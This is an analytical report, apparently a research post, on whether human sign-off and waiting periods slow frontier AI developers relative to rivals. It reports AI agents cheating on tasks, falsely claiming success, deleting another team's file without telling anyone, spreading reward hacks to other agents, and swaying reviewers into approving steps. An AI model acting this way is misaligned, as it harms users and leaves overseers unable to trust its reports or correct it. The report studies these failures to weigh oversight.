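The nuclear rule measures each change against the current safety report, which includes earlier changes that the operator made without approval. A series of minimal increases in risk could pass one at a time, although fixed limits on the barriers that contain radioactive material restrict the total increase. annawang's rule for checkpoints avoids this problem by always comparing with the last approved model.

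An expiry date guards against a different kind of drift, in which better algorithms let the same chip-hours produce a more capable model. At the pace assumed above, an experiment at the compute limit can achieve about six times as much after a year as when the reviewer set the limit, but only 17% more after a month. Monthly renewal would keep the limit close to what the reviewer intended, and it needn't cause any delay if the developer applies before the old envelope expires.

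The last safeguard is a mandatory pause before any full training run, when a reviewer can examine the accumulated changes together. This is the less burdensome of the two gates per generation, but it misses improvements that need no large run, such as better tools or instructions for the agents. To cover those, the company would also need to require approval before a substantially changed agent began research.

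Cumulative limits work less well if progress accelerates. At ten times the current pace, the developer would reach a 10% limit every two days, and the reviewer would have about nine hours to decide after a request made at 8%. The reviewer would have to raise the limit and let larger changes through, decide within a working day each time, or make the research wait.

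## Can human review make research faster?

Review takes time, but it can also save time by catching errors. A flawed experiment wastes the hours spent running it, and a false result can mislead researchers for weeks. If reviewers caught enough of these errors, a developer that required human approval would progress faster than one without review.

### The break-even rule

On average, a review saves time if

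$$f \cdot c \cdot L > t$$

Here $f$ is the chance that the work has a flaw, $c$ is the share of flaws the reviewer catches, $L$ is the time lost to a flaw that gets through, and $t$ is the time the review takes. $L$ excludes the work of fixing the flaw, which the developer has to do either way.

Suppose 5% of experiments have a flaw, reviewers catch 60% of flaws, and each flaw they miss wastes 24 hours. A review then saves an average of 0.05 × 0.6 × 24 hours, or about 43 minutes. If the review takes 30 minutes, the developer gains about 13 minutes per experiment, but it loses hours if the request waits overnight.

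Now suppose a full training run also has a 5% chance of a flaw, reviewers catch half of such flaws, and a missed one ruins all 90 days. Review then saves 2.25 days on average, so a 14-day review takes more time than it saves. It would break even only if 31% of runs had a flaw, or if each missed flaw wasted 560 days. Ninety days is already pessimistic, because a developer that notices a flaw on day 40 can stop the run. Review might still save money, since a ruined run wastes a huge cluster for months, while the company can use the same chips for other work during a review.

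### How often does automated research go wrong?

The safety-testing company Gray Swan launched its *Frontier Hazard Tracker* in December 2026 to measure how often agents cheat on ordinary tasks. It averages the share of runs that involve cheating over 25 scenarios. *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals* (Faisal, 2026) describes one agent that had to free up space in a shared cache. The agent deleted a large file that another team was using and finished without reporting the deletion.

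Cheating rates range from 0.8% to 62.8%. The table shows the first example recalculated with some of these rates in place of the 5%, treating every cheat as a flaw that wastes a day.

| Model | Runs with cheating | Time saved by one review |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra (OpenAI) | 0.8% | 7 minutes |
| Claude Fable 5.2 (Anthropic) | 4.1% | 35 minutes |
| Gemini 4 Neon (Google) | 8.0% | 69 minutes |
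| Grok 4.7 (xAI) | 50.9% | 7.3 hours |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash (Google) | 62.8% | 9 hours |

A 30-minute review would slow down a developer whose agents behaved like Astra but save a lot of time for one that relied on Flash. The seven models that cheat least all come from OpenAI and Anthropic, so two of the leading developers would gain the least from checking for cheats. However, the rates are imprecise. Claude Opus 5.5's cheating rate was also 4.1%, with a confidence interval from 1.2% to 7.8%, which puts the value of a review between 10 and 67 minutes.

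Agents seem to cheat more on harder tasks, and many research tasks may turn out to be impossible. *Automated alignment is harder than you think* (Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues, 2026) cites developers' own tests of earlier models on impossible coding tasks, in which Claude Opus 4.7 tried to cheat 45% of the time and GPT-5.5 falsely said it had finished 29% of the time.

Asking agents about their work is a poor substitute for checking it. The Next Web's *Every frontier AI model the UK tested for cheating cheated* reports that all five models cheated in cyber tests by the UK's AI Security Institute. When the institute asked about the cheating afterwards, the models said it was wrong less than half the time.

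Whole research projects go wrong far more often than 5% of the time, through honest mistakes as well as cheating. In *Beyond the Text*, Shen, Wu and colleagues (2026) examined 96 projects in which AI agents had tried to improve published AI methods. In 28 of them, or 29%, the report didn't match the code. The most common problems were code that did something substantially different from the reported method and test data that had leaked into training. Only 25 projects were both consistent and reproducible, although missing files explain some of the failures to reproduce.

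Other studies found even higher rates:

- Alfaqeeh, Horani and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond fabrication*, report that only 21 of 135 AI-written papers on open research problems passed an integrity check by an AI judge. A different judge passed twice as many in a sample of 30, so the exact rate means little.
- *Winning Reviews, Losing Discovery?* (2026) cites a test of an early automated researcher in which five of 12 experiments failed and four of the seven resulting papers contained wrong numbers.
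- *Autonomous Research Agents* (2026), a survey, describes an agent that claimed success on all eight of its tasks when none of the results had been verified. The problem went away once the system's designer built in mandatory checks.

Many of these errors would waste little computing time, though. Alfaqeeh and colleagues traced individual numbers by hand and found that about four in five of the unsupported ones were real results that the agent had attached to the wrong experiment, metric or run. Such a mistake can mislead a researcher who relies on the report, but it doesn't ruin the experiment.

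### What does a missed flaw cost?

Frontier developers don't appear to have published how often they lose training runs or how much time they waste on flawed experiments. The nearest data come from Reward Hacking in the Wild, whose page *Your AIs don't do what you want. This is really bad* collects 3,607 users' public reports of agents misbehaving. About 79% of the incidents did little or no damage, 17% took real effort to recover from, and 3% did irreversible or critical harm. Nobody has verified the reports, an AI sorted them by severity, and people probably post about serious incidents more often than trivial ones.

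If 29% of experiments had a flaw, as in the projects that Shen and colleagues checked, and a fifth of those flaws wasted a day, about 6% of all experiments would lose a day. That is close to the 5% in the first example. The calculation combines two unrelated sets of data, so it shows only that the example is plausible.

Work on capabilities also exposes many of its own errors. Bowkis and colleagues point out that developers can usually measure the abilities they are trying to improve. They train a model, test it, adjust the method and repeat, so a mistake in one experiment often shows up in the next. Researchers can't test safety this way, because they can't let a dangerous model cause serious harm to see whether it would. The flaws that supporters of sign-off most want to catch may therefore not slow a developer at all, in which case finding them in review would make the model safer without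 saving any time.

The feedback isn't always reliable, even for capabilities. Pu and colleagues cite a self-improving system whose scores on its own acceptance tests rose while an outside measure of correctness fell. A developer relying on such scores could spend weeks building on gains that didn't exist.

A single cheat can also spread. Vaid (2026), in *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking*, ran 17 experiments with 20,111 agents that could see their teammates' work. Of those that saw a teammate's cheat accepted, 94% cheated too. On new problems, with no teammates' work to copy, 70% of the agents that had earlier seen an accepted cheat broke the rules again, compared with 32% of those that had started from an empty record. In networks of 256 agents, 44% of those with a cheating neighbour cheated, against 2% of the others.

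This makes it more valuable to catch a cheat early, since $L$ includes every later experiment that copies it, and less valuable to catch it late. Most agents copied a cheat even when it was labeled "rejected", and in a test with an AI reviewer, 34% still cheated after the reviewer rejected the cheat. To get the full benefit, a developer would have to check results before other agents see them, or hide the rejected ones.

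A reviewer approving an experiment before it runs can spot a bad design, but can't catch cheating that happens during the run. They may catch it when the agent asks to start the next experiment, if they also check the last result.

### How many flaws do reviewers catch?

In *DiscoveryAgent*, Queen, Ciucă and colleagues (2026) planted 36 errors in an AI-written research paper and gave eight reviewers an hour each to find them. Four reviewers had only the paper and the code, and found an average of 0.25 errors, or 0.7%. The other four also had an AI assistant that could search the complete record of the research, and found an average of 3.5, or about 10%.

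At the lower rate, an hour of review would save only ten minutes on average, even if every experiment had a flaw that wasted a day. At the higher rate, it would save as much time as it took if 43% of experiments had such a flaw. Real catch rates are probably higher than these. The study was tiny, Queen and colleagues had removed the easy errors, and nobody could write up 36 errors in an hour. A reviewer who signs off on one experiment also has much less to read. Still, a 60% catch rate looks optimistic for a person working without AI help.

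Reviewers do better when they can see how the work was done. *Winning Reviews, Losing Discovery?* cites a study in which audits based on a paper alone were right 53.7% of the time on a balanced set of cases, barely better than the 50% expected from guessing. With the files from the research process, accuracy rose to 81.5%.

Bowkis and colleagues expect the remaining errors to get harder to find, even if the agents aren't trying to deceive anyone. Developers train AI on human approval, which removes only the mistakes people notice. AI also makes mistakes that a person would hardly think to look for. For example, an agent might name a file "scheming_test.py", revealing the test's purpose to the model being tested. And agents produce so much work that reviewers feel pressure to hurry and may approve it without reading it.

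Conitzer (2026), in *Is Recursive Self-Improvement Safe?*, adds that people may approve steps they no longer understand because the AI argues that the steps are safe. Conitzer compares them to a judge deciding on bail who sees that a computer has labelled the defendant "high-risk". If experienced judges tend to defer to a simple system in familiar cases, reviewers will find it much harder to overrule an AI that knows more than they do. In the rule, $c$ would fall as AI improved, while each hour of review would hold up more progress.

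Reviewers also stop sound work by mistake, which the simple rule leaves out. With false alarms, review saves time only if

$$f \cdot c \cdot L > t + (1-f) \cdot a \cdot d$$

where $a$ is the share of sound experiments that the reviewer wrongly stops, and $d$ is the time it takes to clear each one up. The AI auditor that Shen and colleagues built to compare reports with code found 23 of the 28 inconsistent projects, but its results imply that it also flagged 16 of the 68 consistent ones. If a human reviewer raised false alarms at that rate and each took an hour to resolve, they would use up the entire 13-minute gain in the first example. The accuracy figures for an older auditing method imply that it found all 28 only by flagging 94 of the 96 projects.

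### Can AI reviewers do it for less?

AI reviewers can already find many flaws that people miss. Queen and colleagues gave an AI auditor the full record of a research project and lists of 50 claims from it, half of which they had altered. The auditor scored 0.965 on F1, a measure from 0 to 1 that penalises both missed errors and false alarms. Without the record, it scored 0.268. The auditor had an easier task than the one given to people, because it only had to judge claims that the researchers had already picked out.

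AI reviewers have weaknesses too. *Autonomous Research Agents* reports that they tend to overrate AI-written papers and mark down those that discuss risks. In one set of tests cited by *Winning Reviews, Losing Discovery?*, they accepted up to 82% of fabricated papers.

Some checks need neither a person nor an AI. Alfaqeeh and colleagues wrote an ordinary program that traces each number in a paper to the run that produced it. The program could certify only about a quarter of the numbers, but people agreed with 92% of those it certified. An AI verifier with the same evidence covered more numbers but accepted about three times as many misattributed ones.

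People may add most by working with such tools. In one session of the human study, the AI assistant reported a numerical error, the reviewer pointed to a figure that contradicted it, and the assistant withdrew the claim. People can also redirect research. Queen and colleagues had their system build two predictors of how mutations affect proteins, one fully automatically and one with a scientist choosing the hypothesis for each round. The scientist's version did better on 134 of 217 tests, but that version also used a stronger AI for most of its experiments, so the scientist's choices may not explain all of the improvement.

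### What would an unrestricted rival do?

If a review saves time, a rival that doesn't require human approval can do it too. The rival can also skip any review that takes more time than it saves, or have an AI do it. Therefore, only review beyond the amount that saves time counts towards the competitive penalty.

Suppose a developer runs 100 experiments one after another. Twenty test something unfamiliar, and 15% of those have a flaw. The other 80 are routine, and 2.5% of those have a flaw, so the average is 5% as before. A person takes 30 minutes per review and an AI takes three minutes. Each catches 60% of the flaws in the experiments it reviews, and each missed flaw wastes 24 hours.

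| Who reviews | Time saved compared with no review |
|---|---|
| A person reviews all 100 | 22 hours |
| A person reviews only the 20 unfamiliar ones | 33 hours |
| An AI reviews all 100 | 67 hours |
| An AI reviews all 100, then a person reviews all 100 | 46 hours |
| An AI reviews all 100, then a person reviews the 20 unfamiliar ones | 74 hours |

Without AI reviewers, a developer that must review everything spends 50 hours on reviews but still finishes 22 hours sooner than one that reviews nothing. It finishes 11 hours later than a rival that picks its reviews well. With AI reviewers, the developer and this rival both go faster, but the gap between them grows to 28 hours because the AI has already caught most of the flaws that a person would have found. Even 28 hours is too low if, as is probable, the flaws that an AI misses are harder than average for a person to find.

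Queen and colleagues already choose reviews in this way with the DiscoveryAgent system. They switch off its built-in AI reviewer while the system explores a new dataset and switch it on when the system tests specific hypotheses. They also save the state of the research at every step, so that less work is lost when a problem is found late. When an audit showed that the system had downloaded test data it was supposed to avoid, they resumed from the end of the fifth round and lost only the later work.

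The same reasoning applies to a full training run. If 5% of runs have a flaw that would waste 90 days, even a reviewer who caught every flaw would save an average of only 4.5 days per run, so a rival trying to save time would never spend longer than that on review. At least 9.5 days of a 14-day review would count towards the penalty, unless the review overlapped with other work.

In the opening accounting formula, $r$ should therefore include only savings that the rival doesn't also make. It can still be above zero if the rival reviews too little. A company in a hurry may do so because it underestimates its error rate or rewards staff for the number of experiments they finish. A rule would protect the bound developer from the same mistake. The evidence that companies review too little is thin. In ordinary software development, neither DORA's research on outside approval nor He and colleagues'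 study of human review found that less oversight led to more failures.

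## How does the penalty compare with the lead between rivals?

The estimated delays range from a few days to several years. How much a given delay hurts a developer depends on how close its rivals are.

### How far apart are the rivals?

The leading American developers are very close together. In October, Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 and OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra shared the top score of 169 on Epoch AI's *Epoch Capabilities Index*, and Google's Gemini 4 Argon scored 166, according to Mantell and Stewart (2026) in *The Epoch Brief*. Mozilla's *The State of Open Source AI* (2026) cites an average gap of eight points between open and closed models, which Epoch AI equates to about four months, so two points correspond to about a month. At that rate, Google was about six weeks behind Anthropic and OpenAI.

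These positions change quickly. Less than three weeks later, Bogaart, Mantell and Stewart (2026) reported in *The Epoch Brief* that Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 had scored a record 174. That is five points above the October leaders, or two and a half months of progress at the average rate.

Open-weight models, which anyone can download and run, are further behind. *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (Raschka, 2026) takes an open model's score and finds when a publicly available closed model first matched it. On 3 December, the best open-weight model, Kimi K3.1 Pro from the Chinese company Moonshot AI, was 93 days behind. The best American one, Amazon's Ergo, was 177 days behind. By this measure, the gap grows by a day each day until a better open model comes out, so Kimi K3.1 Pro was only 64 days behind when Moonshot released its weights on 4 November. Mozilla estimates the gap at 4.4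 months, using METR's data on the length of tasks that models can complete.

The gap seems to be wider in cybersecurity. Epoch AI estimated it at six to seven months in October (Barry, *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber*). The best open model at the time, GLM-5.3, scored between two OpenAI models from March and April, though some scores rest on only a few tests. The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) estimated a gap of four to seven months in July, down from six to ten through most of 2025. AISI's *Kimi K3.1 Pro performs comparably to Claude Mythos 5* (2026) reports that the gap has broadly held since.

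Any such measurement depends on the choice of tests. Cloutier, Kan and colleagues (2026) argue in *Are Open Models Catching Up?* that comparing models from different years on one fixed set of benchmarks is a mistake, because each benchmark reflects the period when it was designed.

Since Kimi is Chinese, Raschka's three months is also an estimate of the gap between the US and China. Other estimates are higher. The AI Futures Project puts the American lead at about four to eight months. *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (StanislavKrym, 2026) quotes Amodei as saying that US companies are rarely more than six to twelve months ahead of Chinese models.

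Some comparisons give a difference in scores, which is hard to convert into months. Bloomberg Intelligence found that Chinese models were 6% behind US models in June, compared with an average of 10% to 15% over the previous year, according to *China narrows the AI gap with the US to a record-low 6%* (2026). But the gap was wider in a British and American test of hacking ability, where Moonshot's earlier Kimi K3 scored 32.2% and the top US models averaged 76.2%, according to Shen's *China’s Kimi K3 well behind US rivals in cyberattack ability, study shows* (2026).

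All these figures describe models that outsiders can test. Raschka notes that companies may have reached the same scores earlier with private models. If an American company uses a model internally for two months before releasing it, and a Chinese rival releases its models at once, a public gap of three months means a real gap of five. The difference between the public and real gaps may grow, because Anthropic has paused the general release of new frontier models until its filters against misuse improve. Followers can hold models back too. Moonshot offered Kimi K3.1 Pro to users in October, before it released the weights, so Raschka's method overstates the company's lag by up to about five weeks.

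### Which delays would change the order?

The table compares the delays with three possible leads. Six weeks is roughly how far Google was from the top in October, three months is Raschka's figure for Kimi, and six months is the middle of the AI Futures Project's range. A delay of under two weeks amounts to less than one point on Epoch AI's index at its average rate of increase, so the table treats it as noise. The figures for the postponement and the two waiting periods come from Lifland's simulations, with the waiting periods measured by how much they delay TED-AI. The rest are rough calculations from earlier sections.

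| Rule for the leading developer | Delay | Rival six weeks behind | Rival three months behind | Rival six months behind |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Review that adds three days per generation | About 6 days | Noise | Noise | Noise |
| One six-week postponement of pretraining, measured by later milestones | 2 to 3 days | Noise | Noise | Noise |
| The same postponement, measured by the next model's arrival | 6 weeks | Erases the lead | Uses about half | Uses about a quarter |
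| 14-day wait for every new model | About 4 weeks | Uses two-thirds | Uses a third | Uses 15% |
| 60 to 90 day wait for every new model | 3.5 to 5 months | Reverses the order | Reverses the order | Uses 60% to 80% |
| Experiment envelope, reviewers always on duty | 11 to 28 days a year | Uses up to two-thirds | Uses up to a third | Uses up to 15% |
| Sign-off on every day-long experiment, office hours only | Up to 5 months a year | Could reverse the order | Could reverse the order | Uses up to 80% |
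| Sign-off on every one-hour experiment, reviewers always on duty | Up to 9 months a year | Could reverse the order | Could reverse the order | Could reverse the order |

A prompt review of each generation would probably not visibly change the rivals' order. Among American companies, however, even the 14-day wait would use up much of a typical lead. If only one company had to wait 60 to 90 days, it would probably lose first place unless it was unusually far ahead.

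The last three rows give the delay for each year of the rival's research. If TED-AI arrives in July 2027, the AI Futures Project's median date, only about seven months remain. Approving day-long experiments only during office hours would then cause a delay of up to about three months, roughly enough to cancel a three-month lead.

The penalty adds to the deficit of a developer that is already behind. If Google had been six weeks behind in October and the only developer required to follow the 14-day rule, it would have reached TED-AI about ten weeks after the leader.

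The table's conclusions are less certain than they look, because the simulated delays are medians and a single release can change a lead by a month or two. The table is also based on the assumption that a rival's progress doesn't depend on the leader's. That is reasonable when the rule covers one American company and its competitors have their own frontier models, but it probably overstates the penalty when the rivals are followers that learn from the leader.

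### When the rule covers every domestic developer

A company that adopts a waiting period on its own gives an advantage to rivals that are only weeks or a few months behind. If every American developer has to wait, the penalty applies only in competition with foreign developers, which are further behind.

Amodei's three-step plan from September reflects this difference. Anthropic committed to the first step on its own: admitting outside evaluators, which takes little time. The second step, limiting the pace of progress, requires companies in democratic countries to coordinate, and Amodei says some forms of coordination are legally difficult without government support. He argues that companies can coordinate their pace without giving up commercial advantage or the American lead.

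The same rule can affect companies differently. A company whose researchers rely heavily on its newest model loses more from a wait than one that still does most of its research by hand. Requiring sign-off on every experiment would favour companies with enough expert staff to review them. Amodei's proposed law would apply only to companies at or near the frontier, according to Parekh, so a company just below the threshold could catch up without waiting. Once it reached the frontier, it would have to follow the rule too, so it could easily join the leaders but would find it hard to overtake them.

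Amodei's claim about the American lead is harder to support from the table alone. A delay of 3.5 to 5 months would use up at least two-fifths of an eight-month lead, and would use up nearly all of a four-month lead or exceed it. The claim is more plausible if Chinese developers slow down when American ones do.

### Why followers slow down too

A follower can make progress by learning from the leader. It can train its own model on the outputs of the leader's stronger model (distillation), adopt methods the leader has discovered, or steal the leader's model or code. If the leader slows down, the follower has less to learn from.

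The AI Futures Project thinks this effect is large. It estimates that China would need about a year to catch up if American companies completely stopped improving their models. At their present pace, Chinese developers would close a gap of four to eight months in four to eight months. The estimate therefore implies that they would progress at a third to two-thirds of that pace without new American work to build on.

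The same numbers give a rough estimate for a slowdown that stops short of a halt. If $L$ is the lead in months, $D$ is the leader's delay and $p$ is the share of its present pace that the follower could keep up alone, then

$$\text{remaining lead} = L - pD$$

With a lead of four months, $p$ is about a third. Making all American developers wait 60 to 90 days would delay them by 3.5 to 5 months and shrink the lead to between 2.3 and 2.8 months. With a lead of eight months, $p$ is about two-thirds, and between 4.7 and 5.7 months would remain. If the follower didn't slow down at all, a leader who started four months ahead would end up between half a month ahead and a month behind.

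However, the one-year estimate is a judgement by a group that supports pacing, and there is little direct evidence on the size of the effect. Ahmed (2026), in *Beijing’s AI ambitions are under threat as models may fall behind*, describes a possible gap of up to nine months as Chinese companies face a crackdown on distillation. Such a gap would suggest that they depend heavily on American models, but Ahmed also cites export controls and immature Chinese chips, so the forecast doesn't isolate the effect of distillation.

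Mozilla's data are consistent with a follower effect but don't prove one. The length of tasks that open models can complete doubles every 3.9 months, compared with 5.5 months for closed models. Copying would help a follower improve faster than the leader, but so would starting from a lower level, where easier improvements remain.

A waiting period may also slow followers less than a halt would. If it restricts only the use of a new model in research, the company can still sell the model, and foreign rivals can start to distil it. They could then use the copy in their own research while the model's maker is still waiting. The copy would probably be weaker than the original, and the waiting period would still delay each later American model.

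Theft could matter more than any of these delays. The AI Futures Project considers American companies' security far too weak to keep out a foreign state. If a rival can steal a model soon after training ends, the leader's advantage lasts only days or weeks, no matter how quickly the leader developed the model. In that case, slowing research while improving security could give the leader a larger advantage later. One of Anthropic's two main reasons for postponing pretraining was the security of its model weights, so part of those six weeks may help protect its lead.

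### Does more computing power protect the leader?

Parrack (2026), in *Can the US Afford to Pace the Frontier?*, argues that America's main advantage is its computing power, not a few months of research. The US has about nine times as much AI computing power as China, and as AI takes over more work, that power can run more AI researchers and experiments. Bogaart and colleagues' figures suggest a similar ratio of about seven to one, with about 72% of the world's AI computing power since 2022 going to the US and about 10% to China. Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, agrees with Amodei that the US is far enough ahead to take reasonable precautions.

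In the earlier simulations, a tenfold cut in compute made takeoff about six times as long. A 60 to 90 day wait, by comparison, would make the remaining time to TED-AI less than twice as long. If the same relationship holds between countries, a developer with nine times its rival's compute could follow the rule and still progress faster during takeoff.

No single American company has all of that compute, though. Parrack considers the objection that China might pool its chips while the US could not. If four American companies split the American total equally, each would have only 2.25 times as much compute as a single Chinese project using all of China's. By the same rough power law, the Chinese project would take about 1.9 times as long as an unrestricted American company. That is close to the slowdown from the waiting period, so the American company would roughly keep its initial lead but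 gain little from its extra chips. Parrack also considers that export controls might fail, which would weaken the argument further.

### Could a small lead be decisive?

The opposite view is that a lead of a few weeks could matter enormously if it comes when AI is improving fastest. *What a compute centric framework says about AI takeoff*, an older analysis, gives a best guess of less than a year from human-level AI to superintelligence unless people choose to go slower. If that step took nine months, a rival three months behind would be only two-thirds of the way through it when the leader finished. The gap in capability could be very large, because the same delay produces a wider gap when progress is faster.

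A repeated waiting period also keeps adding delay between SAR and TED-AI. Someone who expects a fast takeoff and a winner-takes-all race therefore has good reason to worry about even a modest rule.

But being first is decisive only if the leader can quickly turn its AI into an advantage that a rival can't undo. According to the same analysis, decisions about deployment affect how fast AI changes a particular field much more than they affect how fast its capabilities grow. A company might have the best AI researcher in the world for a month and still need years to build factories or win over customers, though a decisive attack on a rival's computers might take far less time. Being first is also decisive only if the rival can't steal the model and doesn't reach a similar level before the leader acts.

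The AI Futures Project answers that the US could speed up again if Chinese dominance became imminent. Ending a waiting period would help immediately, because companies could start using models they had already finished. But the government would have to recognise the danger in time. Public benchmarks reveal a rival's progress only when it releases a model, and in a very fast takeoff a few weeks' warning might not be enough.

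### What has waiting cost Anthropic so far?

Anthropic has published no estimate of how much revenue or lead it has lost through its postponement and its 14-day wait. Amodei says the company has at many points "given up revenue or substantial chunks of our commercial lead" for its mission, but he is describing the company's whole history and gives no amounts.

Anthropic has probably lost few sales to the postponement so far. A pretraining run that started in November would normally still be under way in December, so customers couldn't have bought the resulting model yet anyway. Any lost sales would come next year, when the model arrives at least six weeks late. The 14-day wait delays research, but Anthropic can still sell the model in question.

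The clearest penalty so far is lost staff time. Parekh reports that Anthropic has already moved dozens of technical staff from its main capability teams to alignment, security and safeguards, and is now moving more than 100 others, including several of its most senior capability leads. Another developer could require human approval without moving that many people, so only part of this penalty would apply to it. The same is true of sales lost to the pause in general releases, because that pause has to do with misuse.

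The rise in Anthropic's shares after the announcement is weak evidence about the cost. Parekh notes that the shares had fallen below their initial offering price of $83 the week before, and other news may have influenced both the fall and the rise.

Releasing a model late could lose Anthropic more business than it would have a year ago, because customers now have better alternatives. Cloutier and colleagues think GLM-5.3 and Kimi K3 can do many of the coding and agent tasks behind Anthropic's rapid growth. Mozilla found that in September the best open model was three points behind the closed leader on a general index, at 60% of the price. Customers who need only a good model can already choose a cheaper one, while those who need the best may wait six weeks for it or switch to another American company.
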